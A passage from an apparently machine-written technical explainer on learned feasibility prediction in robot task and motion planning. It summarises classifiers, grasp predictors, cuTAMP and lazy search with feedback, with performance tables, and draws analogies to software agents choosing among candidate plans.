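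The classifier was right about 96% of the time on scenes like those in its training data, but always answering "feasible" would have been right about 86% of the time. The classifier caught about 87% of the infeasible movements and wrongly rejected about 2.5% of the feasible ones. A system that rejected a plan whenever the classifier labeled any movement infeasible would wrongly reject about 22% of plans consisting of ten feasible movements, assuming the classifier's errors are independent.

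With the classifier, planning was about ten times faster in a variety of tabletop scenes. It was slightly slower in a scene where the first plan worked, because there were no failed attempts to avoid. Generating the training data took two days on a desktop computer. If each avoided timeout saves 30 seconds, about 5,800 of them would make up for those two days. A different robot needs new training data.

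Wells and colleagues also extended the classifier to scenes unlike its training data. They replaced a teapot or wineglass with a box small enough to fit inside it, ignored extra fixed obstacles, and tested larger groups of objects one pair at a time. These simplifications make a scene look emptier than it is, so they tend to let impossible movements through instead of rejecting possible ones. Letting an impossible movement through is the better error because it wastes one timeout, while a wrong rejection can send the planner through many useless alternatives. They prove that the simplifications add no false rejections if the classifier is always right about two boxes. A real classifier makes mistakes, and testing more pairs gives it more chances to reject a feasible movement.

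The neural network in *Deep Visual Heuristics* (Driess, Oguz and colleagues, 2020) takes a depth image instead of a list of measurements, along with an outline of the object to grasp. It predicts which of 24 possible grasps with two arms will work. All 24 predictions together took 2 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while computing a motion took 0.5 to 1.1 seconds for a typical feasible grasp and up to 17 seconds for an infeasible one.

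Recent predictors handle more realistic scenes. Ansari and colleagues trained theirs on camera data from cluttered tables with everyday objects. On unseen objects, it correctly classified 98.5% of the feasible grasps and 97.1% of the infeasible ones. By the break-even rule, a prediction that takes about 7 milliseconds and catches 97.1% of failures that take 754 milliseconds each saves time if more than about 1% of grasps are infeasible. In their data, 76% were. For the same type of network, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 200,000 examples mainly reduced false rejections, from 10.9% of feasible grasps to 1.5%, while performance on infeasible grasps improved only slightly.

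The labels in that data set came from a motion planner limited to 10,000 iterations. The network therefore learned to predict whether this planner would succeed, and the planner can fail even when a path exists. Wells and colleagues' training data has the same weakness, although they ran the planner up to three times on each example to make missed paths less likely.

*Learning to Predict Action Feasibility for Task and Motion Planning* extends feasibility prediction from a tabletop to the robot's whole workspace and reports up to 90% less time spent on geometric planning in complex problems. In *Sequence-Based Plan Feasibility Prediction for Efficient Task and Motion Planning*, Yang, Garrett and colleagues (2022) predict whether a whole plan has workable motions, so the prediction can account for conflicts between steps. Their system generates and ranks 100 candidate plans, and Ansari and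 colleagues object that generating so many itself takes a lot of computation. In *Deep Visual Reasoning*, Driess, Ha and Toussaint (2020) have a network propose the action sequence from an image of the scene.

An accurate prediction of whether planning will succeed can still miss failures during execution. *Execution-Aware Pre-Execution Ranking for Grasp-Conditioned Robotic Placement* (2026) points out that a placement with no collision at its final position may still fail on the way there or after the robot lets go. It therefore trains its predictor on the results of both planning and simulated execution.

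### Order the candidates or discard them

A planner can use predictions to decide which candidates to try first or which to rule out. Driess and colleagues tested both uses with their 24 grasps. In the first version, the planner tried the grasps in order of predicted success until one worked. In the second, it also gave up on the scene once every remaining grasp had a predicted probability of success below a threshold. The table gives the average number of motion problems the planner had to solve in scenes with one object.

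| Use of the predictions | Feasible scene | Infeasible scene | Feasible scenes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, grasps in random order | 5.3 | 24 | none |
| Ordering only | 1.1 | 24 | none |
| Discarding below 5% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Discarding below 20% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| Discarding below 50% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0% |

If a planner uses predictions only to order candidates, a wrong prediction delays a good candidate, but the planner still reaches it if the list is finite or the search keeps returning to postponed candidates. Discarding candidates can remove the only one that works. In the database example, a predictor trained on old logs might have learned that large copies to C usually fail. An agent that uses the predictor for ordering tries the other locations first, then tries C and finds the plan that works. An agent that discards C reports that the task is impossible.

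However, ordering saves nothing when no candidate works, since the planner still tries all 24 grasps. Discarding grasps rated below 20% reduced the work in infeasible scenes 48-fold, saving 23.5 motion problems per scene, but added a 0.3% risk of missing the solution in each feasible scene. Since about half the test scenes were infeasible, discarding is better unless missing a solution is worse than solving roughly $23.5 / 0.003 \approx 7{,}800$ unnecessary motion problems. That risk is acceptable for a robot tidying a table, but probably not for an agent deciding whether a patient's data is recoverable.

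The calculation also assumes that new tasks resemble the test scenes. When Driess and colleagues trained the network on scenes with a single object and then added a second one, it produced 70% false rejections. Training with two objects largely solved the problem, even for scenes with nine. A designer can't count on noticing such a change in time. If the network were used only to decide which options to try first, its errors would only slow the search.

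A planner can also discard candidates provisionally. Wells and colleagues' planner initially skips every plan that contains a movement classified as infeasible. Whenever it runs out of plans, it raises the motion planner's time limit and goes through them again. Once the limit passes a set value, the planner ignores the classifier, so a wrong prediction cannot permanently rule out a solution. *Spatial Reasoning via Deep Vision Models for Robotic Sequential Manipulation* (2023) uses a simpler version. Its planner first considers only the objects that a network has marked as relevant, and if it finds no plan, it searches again with all the objects.

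An LLM agent with a limited budget may never check the candidates it has postponed. It should then answer "unknown" and list the candidates it skipped, because a low predicted chance of being feasible doesn't prove that a candidate is infeasible.

### Learning during the search

A planner can also estimate feasibility from its own failures on the current task, without training data. cuTAMP, the planner in Shen, Garrett and colleagues' *Differentiable GPU-Parallelized Task and Motion Planning* (2024), does this. For each plan skeleton, it uses a graphics processor to sample up to thousands of combinations of grasps, positions and arm configurations, then counts how many satisfy each constraint. A constraint that no sample satisfies lowers the skeleton's score sharply, and the planner refines the skeletons with the best scores first.

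cuTAMP also reuses these failures. In one task, a robot must press three buttons, but its arm is too short to reach the blue one without a stick. No sample satisfies the constraint for pressing the blue button by hand, so the planner sets aside every other skeleton that contains the same constraint, whatever else the robot does in it. Since a failure to find a sample isn't proof, the planner draws new samples for that constraint from time to time. If one succeeds, all the skeletons that it had set aside return to the queue.

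Better estimates take longer to compute. The table shows how the number of samples per skeleton affected the button task, where the planner succeeded in all ten trials at each setting.

| Samples per skeleton | Skeletons tried in detail | Time to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.6 | 4.5 s |
| 64 | 1.2 | 2.9 s |
| 512 | 1.0 | 4.4 s |
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 10.8 s |

With 32 samples, the planner wasted time on bad skeletons. With 2,048, it always tried a workable skeleton first but took almost four times as long as with 64. Storing samples and reusing them for other skeletons reduced the time with 512 samples to 1.5 seconds, so a check that is too slow to repeat can still be worthwhile if its results apply to many plans. That time reflects the effect of reusing samples, not of setting skeletons aside. Shen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of cuTAMP eventually finds a solution if a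 sufficiently robust one exists, but the proof leaves out the feasibility score.

Lazy search with feedback, which Khodeir, Sonwane and colleagues (2022) describe in *Policy-Guided Lazy Search with Feedback for Task and Motion Planning*, never removes an action from the search. It is "lazy" because it waits for a complete skeleton before sampling any grasps or positions. For each sampler that an action needs, the planner records attempts and successes and estimates the action's feasibility as

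$$\phi = \min \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{attempts} + 1},$$

where the minimum is over those samplers. An untried action has $\phi = 1$. After nine failures in nine attempts, $\phi$ is 0.1. One version of the planner gives each action a cost of $1/\phi$, so this action now counts as ten steps instead of one. The next search avoids it if there is a detour of fewer than nine extra untried actions, and otherwise tries it again. The estimate also carries over to other skeletons that would sample the same values in the same way.

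Khodeir and colleagues gave each planner 90 seconds per problem on two processor cores. They trained their learned policy, a network that suggests the next action, on solutions to smaller problems. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Problem type | PDDLStream | Lazy search with a standard planning heuristic | Lazy search with the learned policy | Learned policy, one skeleton only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
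| Random rearrangement | 72.0% | 91.8% | 99.0% | 83.8% |
| Clutter | 55.4% | 61.0% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Stacking | 61.4% | 88.0% | 91.6% | 76.2% |
| Sorting | 77.2% | 68.0% | 97.2% | 51.4% |
| Irrelevant objects nearby | 86.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 98.6% |

Khodeir and colleagues attribute the improvement over PDDLStream to the feedback, but the two planners also search in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The difference between the last two columns shows how much it helps to try other skeletons after a failure, especially in clutter, where the policy's first suggestion often fails. Feedback isn't enough by itself, since the planner solved only 12% to 45% of the problems when it had neither the policy nor a planning heuristic to guide the search toward the goal.

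The best version in the table kept only the most promising branch at each step of its search. This can discard the branch that leads to a solution, but the version still did better within 90 seconds than one that kept every branch. A guarantee of eventually finding a solution is therefore less useful when time is short.

A software agent can keep the same counts for its tools. If server C has failed to respond on all three attempts, $\phi$ is 0.25, and the agent should prefer another good location if one exists, but it can still try C again if not. The missing write permission on B, however, is a confirmed fact, so the agent should rule B out until the owner changes the permission.
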